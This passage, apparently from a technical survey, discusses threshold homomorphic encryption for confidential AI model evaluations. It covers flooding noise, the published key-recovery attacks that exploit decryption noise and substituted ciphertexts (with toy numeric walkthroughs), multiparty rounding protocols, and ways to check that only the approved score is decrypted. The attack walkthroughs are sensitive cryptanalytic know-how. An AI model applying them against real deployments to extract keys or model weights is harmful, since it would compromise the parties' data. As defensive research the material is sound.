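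Lattigo's own examples suggested flooding noise of 2³⁰, but an attacker can double a ciphertext's noise until it is far larger than any fixed amount of flooding. With a 101-bit modulus and messages up to 65,536, decryption fails only when the total noise reaches about 2⁸⁴, so flooding of 2³⁰ almost never causes an error by itself. A ciphertext whose noise is exactly zero therefore keeps decrypting to 0 however often the attacker doubles it, and it gives one equation in the key with no unknown noise. Checri and colleagues identified 13 such ciphertexts among 600. This version of the attack has to examine about 50 times as many ciphertexts as the original, but they still consider it practical.

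The flooding noise must therefore grow with the noise in the ciphertext being decrypted, as the bound in the previous section requires. For five parties and four sequential multiplications, Checri and colleagues found that proper flooding raised OpenFHE's modulus from 240 to 310 bits and made each multiplication 45% slower. When the longer modulus required twice as many coefficients, multiplication took 3.2 to 4.3 times as long.

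### Shamir shares and remainders

Some threshold schemes leak even with enormous flooding noise. In 2018, Boneh and colleagues published a scheme in which any t of N parties can decrypt with Shamir shares. It multiplies both the flooding noise and the ciphertext noise by (N!)², the multiplier from the previous section. Cho, Kim and Lee show in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing* that t − 1 colluding parties can learn information that an honest party's flooding noise was meant to hide.

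Take three people, any two of whom can decrypt, and suppose the third is the attacker. Here (N!)² is 36. The first person's weight is 3/2, so flooding noise of f enters the result as 36 × 3/2 = 54 times f. The third person subtracts the message and its own noise, which leaves 36e + 54f, where e is the ciphertext noise before the multiplication by 36. Dividing by 18 gives

2e + 3f.

The total's remainder after division by 3 depends only on e, however large f is. With e = 1 and f = 1000, the total is 3002 and the remainder is 2. If e were 0 the remainder would be 0, and if e were −1 it would be 1. An attacker who knows that e is one of these three values can therefore find it exactly, and with enough known noise values can recover the key by linear algebra, as before.

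Real ciphertext noise is far larger than 1, so in a group of three the attacker would learn only a remainder. Even this contradicts the scheme's security proof, which omitted one of the weights. In larger groups, the remainders reveal much more. Cho and colleagues estimate, from a fit to experiments, that when decryption requires 50 of 100 parties, 49 colluding parties could recover noise of up to about 2⁴¹ at least half the time. If the colluding parties also combined partial decryptions from many honest parties, they could recover noise of up to about 2¹³⁰.

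Multiplying the ciphertext noise by (N!)⁴ instead repairs the proof. In the example, the attacker would be left with 1296e + 54f = 54 × (24e + f), and a large f would hide e again. But Cho and colleagues show that this repair fails with current libraries, which add ciphertexts without refreshing their noise. The attacker asks for the sum of K copies of an encryption of 0, where K is the inverse of (N!)⁴ modulo q. K cancels (N!)⁴ and leaves e without the factor that protected it. Refreshing the noise after every addition would prevent this but would be very slow.

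An owner and an evaluator with additive shares are not exposed to this attack, because both their weights are 1. Three organisations can also avoid it by applying their weights before adding the noise.

### Averaging the noise away

Averaging k decryptions of the same ciphertext reduces the flooding from σ to σ/√k, as the previous section mentioned, but leaves the ciphertext noise unchanged. Ciphertext noise of size B becomes visible once σ/√k has fallen to about B, which takes roughly

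k ≈ (σ/B)²

decryptions. Flooding eight times as large as the ciphertext noise lasts for about 64 repeats, and flooding a million times as large lasts for about a trillion. Every extra bit of flooding quadruples the number.

*HE-OFT* examines the effect of too little noise on a real system, in which clients send encrypted queries to a jointly trained classifier under threshold CKKS. The implementation it measured used flooding noise only eight times as large as the noise of a fresh encryption, which is the value its library uses in tests. A client that repeats a query gets the same ciphertext decrypted again with new flooding noise. If that client colludes with the server, which holds the ciphertext, they can average the answers, round the result to the exact value of the decrypted polynomial and solve for the joint key.

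Rounding works only if the averaged error is below half a unit in each of the 32,768 coefficients, which takes about 81σ² repeated queries. With ten parties, that is roughly 500,000 queries, about as many as the system might allow.

*HE-OFT* therefore recommends flooding of 2²⁵, which it says puts key recovery "far beyond any query budget". The same formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ repeats. All 150 trial decryptions still returned the right label with the larger noise.

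However, the ciphertext noise would be exposed long before the key, and it can carry information about the model and the data. For a classifier with 100 classes, this noise had a standard deviation of 2^16.8, so (σ/B)² is only about 86,000. The general bound nB/σ is also far above 1 at these sizes, so it gives no guarantee even for a single decryption. *HE-OFT* acknowledges that the setting falls short of what its security proof requires. The recommendation is reasonable if averaging is the best attack available, but nobody has proved that it is.

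### What a cap on releases buys

A model evaluation releases very few results. The attack on SEAL's BFV took 664,138 decryptions, and in a two-party test the owner would have to take part in every one. An owner who has agreed to release one score, or even 50 subscores, would presumably notice the extra decryptions.

The parties can turn this into a security parameter by fixing the number of releases, Q, before they make their keys. The previous section's example used flooding noise of 2⁷⁴, with n = 2¹⁴ and ciphertext noise of 2²⁰. Suppose the parties cap releases at 16 and use flooding noise of 2⁵⁰ instead, which shortens the modulus by 24 bits. An averaging attack would take about 2⁶⁰ decryptions. The attacker's advantage across all 16 releases is at most QnB/σ = 2⁻¹², or one in 4,096.

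Cryptographers usually require an attacker's odds of success to be much lower than that. But more computing power doesn't improve these odds, as it would against a short key, and the cap prevents the attacker from getting more decryptions. The smaller noise seems defensible for a one-off test, particularly if the 24 bits let the parties avoid doubling n. If they don't, the benefit is small, and an owner with valuable encrypted weights should probably keep the larger noise.

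A cap on decryptions cannot fully replace flooding, because in CKKS without flooding, one unrounded score is enough to reveal the key. The one-decryption attack on OpenFHE, by contrast, needs a strange computation that no evaluation would include. IND-CPA^D lets the attacker choose any computation. In 2024, Alexandru and colleagues proposed a weaker "application-aware" definition. As Checri and colleagues summarise it, this definition ties security to a stated class of computations and a stated way of estimating their noise.

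This definition suits an evaluation because the parties have already agreed to run one model on one set of questions and add up the marks. They can calculate the largest noise that this computation produces and refuse to decrypt anything other than its result. That would rule out doubling an encryption of zero 44 times, as well as Cho and colleagues' sum of K copies. The definition protects the parties only if they can tell that a ciphertext came from the agreed computation.

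They should also refuse to decrypt the same ciphertext twice. Each can keep a list of the ciphertexts it has helped to decrypt, and if one of its messages gets lost, it can resend a saved copy instead of drawing fresh noise. An attacker can bypass the list by adding a new encryption of 0, which changes the ciphertext but not the score. *HE-OFT* points out that the changed ciphertext has different noise, so it counts as a new sample, and the flooding noise has to be large enough for the total number of samples. That requires half a bit of extra noise for each doubling of the number of decryptions, while the simpler bound used here requires a whole bit.

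Failed runs should count towards the cap as well. For several of the attacks Stehlé lists, the attacker needs to know only whether a decryption worked, and an evaluator who reports that a score looks wrong and asks for another run reveals this. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) recovered an ordinary CKKS key in Lattigo from a client's accept-or-reject responses alone. They needed about 6,800 responses for a key with 4,096 coefficients. The server in their attack sends specially crafted ciphertexts, which the IND-CPA^D game doesn't allow, so a scheme that meets the definition can still be vulnerable. But each response reveals at most one bit, so 16 responses would leave nearly all of the key unknown.

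When decryption needs both parties' shares, either party can enforce the cap on releases alone by refusing to send another partial decryption. If any two of three parties can decrypt, the evaluator could get 16 releases with the owner's help and 16 more with the third party's, while both helpers believed the cap had held. *HE-OFT* describes the same problem for its query limit, and suggests either requiring every party to take part in decryption or running a separate counter that all parties trust.

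If the parties exceed the cap, the guarantee weakens in proportion. With flooding of 2⁵⁰, the bound reaches one in four after 16,384 releases and soon afterwards guarantees nothing, although averaging would still be far from feasible. With flooding only a few times larger than the ciphertext noise, a few dozen repeats could expose that noise, and enough additional repeats could expose the joint key. A party that recovered the key could decrypt every ciphertext it had kept, including the questions, any encrypted weights and the model's individual answers. The other party would see no sign of this, and new keys would protect only what the parties encrypted afterwards.

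## Can the parties decrypt safely with less noise, or none?

In the earlier example, the parties needed flooding noise of 2⁸⁴ to release about a thousand results, although the ciphertext noise it had to hide was only 2²⁰. Several groups have tried to narrow that gap. Some argue that a finer analysis justifies less flooding. Others run the encrypted computation with small parameters and make room for the large noise just before decryption. The newest protocols round the result inside a multiparty computation, so nobody sees the ciphertext noise and flooding is unnecessary.

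### Ratios instead of differences

The bound nB/σ comes from statistical distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities. Rényi divergence compares the probabilities by their ratio instead. For two bell curves with standard deviation σ whose centres are a distance d apart, the divergence of order 2 is

R = exp(d²/σ²).

If an attack works with probability p against simulated partial decryptions, it works with probability at most √(R·p) against real ones.

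In the earlier example, each of 2¹⁴ coefficients has ciphertext noise of up to 2²⁰, and the parties release 2¹⁰ results. The squared distances add up to at most 2¹⁴ × 2⁴⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2⁶⁴. Flooding noise with a standard deviation of 2³² therefore gives R = exp(1), or about 2.7, and takes up 52 fewer bits than noise of 2⁸⁴.

Whether 2.7 is small enough depends on what the attacker has to guess. If it has to guess a 128-bit secret, its chance of success is 2⁻¹²⁸ against the simulated messages and at most √(2.7 × 2⁻¹²⁸) against the real ones, which is below 2⁻⁶³. But if it has to guess a coin flip, as in the IND-CPA^D game, its chance against the simulated messages is already one half. The bound for the real messages is then √(2.7/2), or about 1.17, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

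Boudgoust and Scholl tried to get around this in *Simple Threshold (Fully Homomorphic) Encryption From LWE With Polynomial Modulus* (2023). They used Rényi divergence to prove one-way security, meaning that an attacker cannot recover a whole random message. They then converted the scheme into one that was supposed to meet the usual standard, IND-CPA. The converted scheme encrypts a random string x and masks each bit of the real message with a bit computed from x. Someone who cannot find x should not be able to predict those bits. The construction also requires circuit privacy, meaning that the computation adds randomness so that its result doesn't reveal how it was computed.

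Passelègue and Stehlé found an attack on the conversion. They built a circuit-private scheme in which, roughly speaking, each computation leaves noise equal to the message times the secret key. To read a ciphertext (a, b), where b = a·s + Δm + e, the attacker encrypts the leading digits of a, runs a computation that leaves that message unchanged, and asks for the result to be decrypted. The rules allow this because the attacker already knows the message. Even with the small flooding noise, the noise in the answer reveals the leading digits of a·s, which the attacker can subtract from b to recover m.

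The attack shows that the conversion isn't safe in general, but it doesn't break any existing library, because the scheme it targets was designed to fail. After Passelègue and Stehlé reported the problem, Boudgoust and Scholl revised their paper to claim only selective security, in which the attacker must choose all its encryptions and computations before seeing the ciphertext it wants to break. An owner and an evaluator could come close to this condition by agreeing on the computation and committing to their inputs before either sees the other's ciphertexts. They would still have to decide who runs the computation, because circuit privacy depends on randomness that the attacker doesn't know, and the evaluator would know that randomness if it ran the test.

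### What a game-based proof gives up

A game-based proof guarantees only the security property its game defines. One-way security, for example, could hold even if partial decryptions revealed half of a model's weights, as long as the attacker couldn't recover all of them. A proof based on a game in which the attacker must tell apart two models with the same score would rule out this leak, but the Rényi bound is too weak for that kind of game.

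Simulation security is more general, because it ensures that the evaluator learns nothing from the owner's message beyond the score, even if the parties build the decryption into a larger protocol, such as one that adds proofs or sends the score to a regulator. Schemes that use small flooding noise and a Rényi analysis don't give this guarantee, because an observer can still tell simulated messages from real ones. Micciancio and Suhl (2023), in *Simulation-Secure Threshold PKE from LWE with Polynomial Modulus*, add that such schemes must limit the number of decryptions in advance, and that their modulus grows with the square root of that limit. This restriction is minor for an evaluation, because the parties should cap the number of decryptions anyway.

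### Small noise for fresh ciphertexts

Micciancio and Suhl achieve simulation security with small flooding noise, but only for ordinary public-key encryption, where nobody computes on the ciphertexts. The usual proof treats the ciphertext noise as a fixed number that must stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Micciancio and Suhl point out that a real attacker doesn't know the noise in a ciphertext that someone else has just created. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the flooding noise has one of 4. The difference between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The simulator can therefore take the public b, subtract the message and add noise of that width. They prove that telling the result from a real partial decryption would require solving a standard lattice problem. The flooding noise can be smaller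 than the ciphertext noise, and it doesn't have to grow with the number of decryptions.

The proof works only if the ciphertext noise follows a bell curve of known width. After a homomorphic computation, the noise depends on the messages, and a party that encrypted some of the inputs knows part of that noise. Passelègue and Stehlé therefore have a server re-randomise the result before the parties decrypt it. The server adds very large noise to b, which hides the ciphertext noise. It then divides both halves of the ciphertext by a large number p and rounds them at random. This shrinks the noise and the modulus together, leaving a small ciphertext whose noise is close to a bell curve of known width. Each party can then protect its share with very little noise.

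This shortens the messages between the parties but does not speed up the test, because the encrypted computation still needs a large modulus to leave room for the server's noise. Shorter messages barely help an evaluation that decrypts a single score.

The server must also be honest. Okada and Takagi (2026), in *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server*, warn that a server colluding with even one party can efficiently recover the secret key. This is a serious problem when the owner or the evaluator also runs the computation. Their schemes do without the server by having the parties round their partial decryptions directly, but the main benefit is again less communication.

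Passelègue and Stehlé also sketch a protocol that may suit an owner who runs the model on its own machines. One party holds a complete homomorphic key, and a server computes on data encrypted under it. Without decrypting the result, the server encrypts it under a joint key for ordinary threshold encryption, so the joint layer sits inside the homomorphic one. The key holder removes the outer layer, and all the parties decrypt the inner one together. In a model test, the evaluator could hold the homomorphic key and the owner could act as the server. Removing the outer layer would give the evaluator a score that is still jointly encrypted, so the owner would keep its veto. But the sketch assumes that the server is separate from the decrypting parties, so this arrangement would need a new security proof.

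### Making room at the end

*Noah's Ark* (Dahl, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) presents the protocol mentioned earlier, which bootstraps a TFHE result to larger parameters just before decryption. Suppose the modulus is 2⁶⁴ and the result has noise of 2⁴⁵. Hiding that noise to within 2⁻⁴⁰ requires flooding noise of 2⁸⁵, which is larger than the modulus. If the parties first bootstrap the result into a ciphertext with a modulus of 2¹²⁸ and noise of 2⁶⁰, the flooding noise is 2¹⁰⁰, which fits easily.

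Bootstrapping uses only public evaluation keys, so one computer can do it without the key holders. The parties then exchange partial decryptions in a single round, and Dahl and colleagues prove the protocol secure by simulation. It also withstands parties who send false messages if they make up less than a third of the group. In a group of two, even one such party exceeds that limit, so an owner and an evaluator would get only the usual passive security from the same technique.

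Zama's *Noise squashing*, a page of documentation for the TFHE-rs library, shows the enlarging step in a short example. The code encrypts the number 42, computes on it, squashes the noise and checks that the result still decrypts to 42. According to a comment in the code, the example leaves out the flooding. Developers who copied it into a threshold system would have to add the flooding themselves.

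### Rounding before anyone looks

Zyskind and colleagues avoid flooding altogether. In their protocol, the two parties hold shares of every intermediate value, and neither sees a meaningful number until the score is revealed.

The earlier toy ciphertext, (417, 997), encrypts a score of 3 with a modulus of 1024 and a scaling factor Δ of 256. The protocol works as follows.

1. Each party applies its key share to the ciphertext. Together they now hold shares of z = Δm + e, which is 770, but neither knows the total. They add 128, half of Δ, so that the noise cannot be negative. The shared value is now 898.
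2. They compute shares of 898 mod 256, which is 130. This is the noise of 2 plus the 128 they added.
3. Each subtracts its share of 130 from its share of 898.
4. They reveal the difference, 768, and divide it by 256 to get 3.

The second step is the hard one. The parties prepare shares of a random mask r between 0 and 255, which neither of them knows. Say r is 200. They add it to the shared value and reveal only the remainder after division by 256. Here 898 + 200 = 1098, so they reveal 74. Since every mask was equally likely, they learn nothing about the shared value from 74. To recover the noise, they subtract the mask and add 256 if the result is negative: 74 − 200 + 256 = 130. They do this on shares, so they also need a shared bit that indicates whether 74 is less than r. The bit has to stay secret because they could use it to tell whether the shifted noise was above 74.

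To get that bit, they compare the numbers digit by digit, writing 74 as 074. For each position they record −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the digit of 74 is smaller than, equal to or larger than the digit of 200, which gives −1, 1 and 1. They then weight these by 4, 2 and 1, so that the leftmost difference decides the sign of the total. Here the total is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, which is negative, so 74 is smaller.

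The parties prepare the comparisons in advance as tables of secret-shared answers for every possible digit. After they reveal 74, they only look up the matching entries. One more table converts the weighted total into the shared bit. For a 64-bit modulus and a one-bit message, they use eight digits, each with up to 256 possible values.

With four parties and a network delay of 1 ms, a decryption took 8.48 ms with the new protocol, compared with 315.62 ms for *Noah's Ark*. Zyskind and colleagues had no public code to test against, so they took the second figure from the *Noah's Ark* paper, which used a similar but not identical machine. *Unlocking Private DeFi With the Next Generation of Threshold FHE Decryption* (2025), a post by Fhenix, which developed the new protocol, gives only 71 to 90 ms for competing methods. Those figures would make the new protocol about 8 to 11 times as fast, instead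 of 37. Because the parties exchange messages in five rounds, a longer network delay also slows the protocol down, and the same decryption took 55.6 ms with a delay of 10 ms.

These times exclude preparation. In a test with two parties, making the tables for 1,000 decryptions took 1.35 seconds and 79 MB of communication per party. Those figures leave out the random material for multiplying shared values, which adds about 4.5 MB per decryption. That is little data for a single score, but a busy service would need about 4.5 GB for every thousand results.

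Besides being faster, the protocol lets the whole encrypted test use the same parameters as it would with a single key, because the score ciphertext needs no extra room for noise. The version that Zyskind and colleagues implemented also attaches an authentication code to every share, a check that ordinary flooding doesn't provide. If the evaluator sends a false value, the owner notices and stops, even though there are only two parties.

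However, hiding the noise doesn't make every ciphertext safe to decrypt. The protocol still returns a wrong result when the noise is too large, so the attacks on exact schemes would work against it too. Zyskind and colleagues warn that honest parties must decrypt only ciphertexts they know to be well formed, and leave it to others to ensure this.

### Ajax

In *Ajax*, Hu and colleagues use a simpler method they call "mask-then-open". In the toy example, the owner's share of 770 is 987 and the evaluator's is 807. Each party divides its share by 256 and keeps the remainder, which gives 219 and 39. These add up to 258, which wraps to 2, the ciphertext noise. The parties therefore get shares of the noise without exchanging messages.

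Those shares add up to the noise only modulo 256, but the parties need shares of it modulo 1024 to subtract it from 770. They prepare a random mask between −128 and 127 and hold shares of it under both moduli. If the mask is 50, they reveal 2 + 50 = 52. Each party then uses its modulo-1024 share of the mask to turn the public 52 into a share of 2, and subtracts that from its share of 770. They combine the results to reveal 768.

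*Ajax* skips the comparison and assumes that adding the mask never causes a wrap. A mask of 126 or 127 would cause a wrap and make the decrypted score wrong by one. The chance of this is the noise divided by Δ, here 2/256. With the parameters that Hu and colleagues chose, it is about 2⁻³⁰. The statistical security level is therefore also about 30 bits, since such errors depend on the ciphertext noise. A one-in-a-billion risk seems acceptable for one score or fifty.

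*Ajax* therefore still needs Δ to be about 2³⁰ times the ciphertext noise. By the earlier calculation, flooding at the same security level would need a factor of about 2³⁵ for two parties, only five bits more. Hu and colleagues contrast their 53-bit modulus with the 80 to 128 bits in schemes that use flooding, but much of that difference presumably comes from those schemes' larger safety margins. They acknowledge that their method shares several limitations of flooding. Zyskind and colleagues' protocol doesn't need this gap between Δ and the noise, because it determines whether a wrap occurred.

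When two parties decrypted over a fast local network, *Ajax* took an average of 0.9 ms per ciphertext, including the preparation. The average is over a batch of 20,000, so it doesn't measure how long a single decryption takes. The parties need two rounds of messages, so decrypting one score over a connection with a 100 ms round trip would take at least 100 ms. The protocol is only passively secure. Hu and colleagues outline an actively secure version and advise against using their current code in real deployments.

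| Protocol | Rounds at decryption | Reported time per ciphertext | Protection against false messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | 1 | 315.62 ms | If fewer than a third of the parties cheat |
| Zyskind and colleagues | 5 | 8.48 ms, without preparation | Detects cheating by all but one party |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 | 0.9 ms, averaged over a large batch | None |

### Decrypting at different times

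The interactive protocols need both parties online at the same time. In an asynchronous scheme, each party computes its partial decryption alone, and anyone can combine the two later. Ordinary flooding with two additive shares allows this. For example, the owner could send its partial decryption on Monday, and the evaluator could add its own on Friday.

Asynchrony is harder when any t of N parties may decrypt, because the parties don't know in advance whose shares will be combined and so can't apply their Shamir weights before adding noise. *Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption* (Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the extra modulus needed to ¾N + t bits, which is about four bits if any two of three parties can decrypt. Before the inputs or the computation are known, the parties can also prepare the proofs that guard against cheating. *Asynchronous Lagrange-Based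 Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra bits further for large groups. In its analysis of 512 parties, the reduction is 30% when half the group must take part and up to 90% when nearly everyone must.

*Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) converts the result into a ciphertext under a separate threshold key just before decryption. Anyone can do the conversion, which takes half a second. In a scheme where any 16 of 512 parties can decrypt, each partial decryption takes 3.7 ms and combining them takes 0.5 ms. *Tulva* still relies on flooding. It works with nearly every homomorphic scheme except CKKS.

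*Tulva*'s security definition also covers an attacker who has collected some partial decryptions of a ciphertext but too few to decrypt it. This matters to an owner and an evaluator if a cloud server sees one party's partial decryption before the other has agreed to send its own. However, *Tulva* depends on a trusted dealer to create the keys, and Cini and colleagues leave designing a replacement to future work. The owner and evaluator would therefore have to find someone they both trust with the complete secret key.

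Cini and colleagues also caution that the practical threshold schemes they compared all use different security definitions, and they know of no results that connect these definitions. Ranking the schemes by speed alone can therefore be misleading.

### What an evaluation needs

Most of this work targets services that decrypt continually, such as blockchains with encrypted account balances. For them, an increase from three decryptions a second to 64,000 is a major improvement. An evaluation might decrypt one ciphertext after hours or days of encrypted computation, so even the slowest protocol here would add well under a second. A few extra rounds of communication between two online organisations would also be no burden.

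Smaller parameters help much more, because they speed up every step of the test. For BFV and BGV, the choice of method depends on whether flooding pushes the modulus past the limit for the current number of coefficients. If it doesn't, and the computation is deep, the extra 58 bits in the earlier example slow the test by only about 7%. Ordinary flooding is then the sensible choice, because it needs one message from each party and has a well-understood proof. If flooding would force the parties to double the number of coefficients, they should consider rounding the score by multiparty computation instead. They can first switch the score ciphertext to a small power-of-two modulus, and if the score occupies a single coefficient, they only have to round that one.

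With TFHE, the parties can enlarge the result and then flood it with noise, which is simple and takes a fraction of a second. If they also want protection against false messages, the protocol by Zyskind and colleagues is better, though its preparation is more complicated. The batch speed of *Ajax* helps them little, and its passive security is a drawback when the parties distrust each other.

Hu and colleagues say that their method extends to CKKS, but CKKS has no fixed boundary between message and noise, so the parties would have to decide which digits to discard. Even then, noise could change the result when the true value is close to a rounding boundary. Converting the score into an exact form before decryption would avoid this.

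The schemes that justify small flooding with a Rényi analysis are the hardest to recommend. They could save about 50 bits, but their proofs cover weaker security goals, and one conversion to the usual standard has failed. Late enlargement and multiparty rounding also keep the computation's parameters small, and they have simulation proofs, so an owner with valuable weights has little reason to rely on the weaker ones.

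## How do the parties make sure that only the approved score leaves?

A party that uses its key share helps decrypt one particular ciphertext, but it cannot see what that ciphertext holds. For example, an evaluator that has run the test on encrypted weights could ask the owner for a partial decryption of the score but send a ciphertext of some weights instead. The owner would then unknowingly help decrypt the weights.

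A substituted ciphertext can hold much more than a score. A score from 0 to 200 carries less than 8 bits of information. A ciphertext with 16,384 coefficients, each holding a number from 0 to 255, carries 16 kilobytes, enough for about 80 characters per question on a 200-question test.

### Ciphertexts that look alike

In the toy example with key shares 5 and −2, the score ciphertext (417, 997) holds a 3. Suppose the evaluator also has an encrypted weight of 2, stored as (205, 104). Both ciphertexts are pairs of random-looking numbers below 1024, so the owner can't tell by looking which one holds the score. The owner could check them against a list of the ciphertexts it uploaded, but the evaluator can evade that check, as with repeated decryptions, by adding an encryption of 0, which changes the ciphertext but not the value it holds.

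*HE-OFT* proves that inspecting a ciphertext more closely wouldn't help a party tell a score from a weight. If an inspection rule made a party noticeably more likely to approve a score than a weight, anyone could use that rule to tell encryptions of the two apart, which the basic security of the encryption rules out. A party that approves the right ciphertext will therefore approve a wrong one just as often, unless it knows something else about where the ciphertext came from. In *HE-OFT*, clients decrypt whatever a server presents to them, so the proof shows that they have to trust the server.

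A substituted ciphertext can also expose the key. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describe an attack on a simple scheme in which decrypting the pair (0, 1) returns the secret key. In a similar attack here, the evaluator submits a ciphertext whose first entry is 100. The owner multiplies 100 by its key share of 5, adds its flooding noise of 19 and sends 519. The evaluator then divides by 100 and rounds to get 5, the owner's whole share.

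The owner might notice a round number like 100, but the evaluator can disguise it by making a fresh encryption of 0, say (417, 229), and adding 100 to the first entry. The owner then computes 517 × 5 + 19, which wraps to 556. The evaluator can estimate the 417's contribution, because 229 − 417 × (−2) wraps to 39. Subtracting 39 from 556 leaves 517, and dividing by 100 and rounding gives 5 again. In a real scheme, a single message like this could reveal every coefficient of the owner's share, even with flooding noise large enough for an honestly generated ciphertext.

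### Opening a single value

*HE-OFT*'s release design is a useful example because it includes a small encrypted evaluation. Several organisations jointly fine-tune a classifier whose final layer exists only as a ciphertext. To choose the more accurate of two candidate versions, each organisation tests both under encryption on data it held back from training, then uploads encrypted counts of correct answers. The server combines these counts into one encrypted score per version and compares the scores without decrypting them.

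The server then multiplies the result by a plaintext mask that has a 1 in the first slot and a 0 in every other slot, where a slot is a position in the ciphertext that holds one number. A quorum of the organisations decrypts the single remaining value, which gives the winning version. The accuracies stay encrypted because, together with the class counts, they would describe each organisation's data.

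The system answers queries in a similar way. The server zeroes every slot except the one that holds the predicted label, and the quorum helps release that label so that only the organisation that asked can read it.

The mask removes leftover values from the ciphertext, but a dishonest server can skip it. For a task with four classes, the final layer fits into one ciphertext, so a single wrong approval could release the whole layer.

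Two key holders can themselves limit what a dishonest evaluator learns if the scoring program places the score in a single coefficient. Each party then sends only that coefficient of its partial decryption instead of all 16,384. With the earlier modulus of 2⁸⁷ and flooding noise of 2⁷⁴, this one number can convey at most about 11 bits, whichever ciphertext it came from. The evaluator might learn one weight or a little about the key share, but not all the weights or the whole key share. This takes no extra computation, so the parties should do it even if they also use the checks below.

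### Recomputing the score ciphertext

Fixing the scoring program before the test is a much stronger check. The parties agree on the code, the parameters and the evaluation keys, and each publishes a hash of its encrypted inputs. Adding and multiplying ciphertexts normally involves no fresh randomness, so running the same program on the same inputs gives the same score ciphertext, bit for bit. If both the weights and the questions are encrypted, each party can run the program itself and refuse to help decrypt anything except the score ciphertext it computed. Neither party learns anything from holding the other's ciphertexts, because it cannot decrypt them alone.

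*HE-OFT* describes this check but doesn't implement it. The check would work there because the server bootstraps ciphertexts alone, using public keys. Some threshold systems instead refresh ciphertexts through a joint protocol in which every party adds random values that a later recomputation would not reproduce. *HE-OFT* also warns against checking only a sample of requests, because one unchecked request is enough to leak the final layer.

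The party checking a model test has to repeat the entire computation, using the same software and preferably the same hardware as the other party. Viand and colleagues note that efficient TFHE implementations rely heavily on floating-point arithmetic, whose last digits can differ between machines.

Recomputing the score shows that the right program was run, but not that its inputs were sensible. Viand and colleagues point out that a party can run the agreed computation on an input with so much noise that the result doesn't decrypt properly. A number outside the expected range causes a different problem, because encrypted comparisons are polynomials that act as a yes-or-no test only within that range. *HE-OFT* explains that outside this range they return some other function of the model's outputs, which could reveal more than a mark would.

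The remedy is for each party to prove that it knows what its ciphertexts contain and that their noise and values are within agreed limits. *HE-OFT*'s theorem about dishonest clients assumes that the clients' inputs meet these conditions, but the system does not include these proofs.

### When the owner keeps its weights in plaintext

If the owner runs the model on its own machines with plaintext weights, the evaluator cannot check the score by recomputing it, because that would require the weights. The evaluator also cannot tell whether the owner ran a model at all, because anyone can encrypt a number such as 190 under the joint public key and submit it as the score.

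The order of the messages can at least protect the questions. The owner sends its partial decryption first, and the evaluator privately combines it with its own. If the result is a piece of a question, or any number above 200, the evaluator stops, and the owner cannot read anything without the evaluator's partial decryption. This is consistent with *HE-OFT*'s proof, because the evaluator decides after seeing the contents. A dishonest owner could still extract almost 8 bits of a question disguised as a plausible score, if the evaluator passes that score on.

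The parties can also make a score harder to fake by separating the marking from the running of the model. The owner runs the model and commits to 200 encrypted choices before it receives the encrypted answer key. The marking uses only ciphertexts, so both parties can do it and compare their results. An owner that wants a higher score must then supply better choices for questions it cannot read. It could do that by running a stronger model than the one it agreed to have tested, and comparing ciphertexts would not reveal the switch.

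### Proofs of correct computation

The owner could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that the score ciphertext is the output of the agreed program. The evaluator can verify this proof without seeing the weights, but it has to check exactly what the proof shows. According to Viand and colleagues, a basic proof shows only that *some* private input leads to the result. For example, if the program computes x·w₁ + w₂, the owner can set w₁ to 0 and w₂ to whatever result it wants, regardless of the question x.

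Viand and colleagues suggest that the owner commit to its weights before the evaluator first checks the model, and that every later proof refer to that commitment. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that, for ordinary, unencrypted inference, such a proof shows that weights exist which match the commitment and produce the model's answer to a given question. The architecture, question, answer and commitment are all public. The proof doesn't show that the owner's customers are using the same weights, so the evaluator needs separate evidence of that, such as similar proofs from the public service.

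Proving inference takes a lot of computation even without encryption. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkGPT, needed 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response on a 192-core machine. The same machine generated the response in 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, concludes that such proofs still need research and development before anyone can use them on frontier models.

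Proving that encrypted inference was done correctly is harder. A single element of a ciphertext can take up 100 to 600 KB, and the steps that control noise involve rounding, which is hard to prove efficiently. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs under CKKS for small neural networks with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and 48 to 192 ciphertext multiplications. One major part of the proof, which checks that numbers stay within range, took from 1 minute 24 seconds to 5 minutes 54 seconds on one processor thread. Based on measurements of the other parts, the researchers estimate that the full proof takes minutes. The previous version of their method needed an estimated 25 seconds on 48 threads for a single multiplication. This is rapid progress, but a language model needs far more multiplications than these networks.

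Simpler computations are already practical. *BioZKFHE* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches an encrypted face against an encrypted database. A committee that shares the decryption key checks a proof of the matching before it decrypts anything, and releases only a minimal answer, such as the matched identity or a rejection. With 10,000 to 40,000 stored faces, the whole process takes about 22 to 44 seconds.

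The proof system is reliable only if whoever makes the proof never learns the secret used to check it. The committee members therefore hold that secret in shares and compute the verdict jointly, without any of them seeing the opened proof. In a test between an owner and an evaluator, the party that runs the model would normally hold one of the two shares, so the check must require both.

A secure enclave could certify the computation with much less work than a proof, so it looks more feasible for a large model. Viand and colleagues consider running the homomorphic program inside an enclave, which certifies which program ran while the encryption keeps the data secret. They wrote in 2023 that such certificates had mostly resisted practical attacks. But the parties would again have to trust the chip maker, and not only for an accurate score, because a forged certificate could lead them to decrypt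 a substituted ciphertext.

Threshold schemes usually don't ensure that only the approved score is decrypted. Brandao (2025) clarifies in *FHE category (S5) in the Threshold Call* that schemes submitted to NIST must withstand parties who deviate from the protocol, but that their designers may assume the ciphertext being decrypted was honestly produced. A scheme could therefore meet NIST's requirements and still decrypt the owner's weights on request. Alexandru and colleagues are considering going beyond these requirements in their submission by adding Laminate, a method for proving correct evaluation in BFV and BGV.

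### Changing the score with a key share

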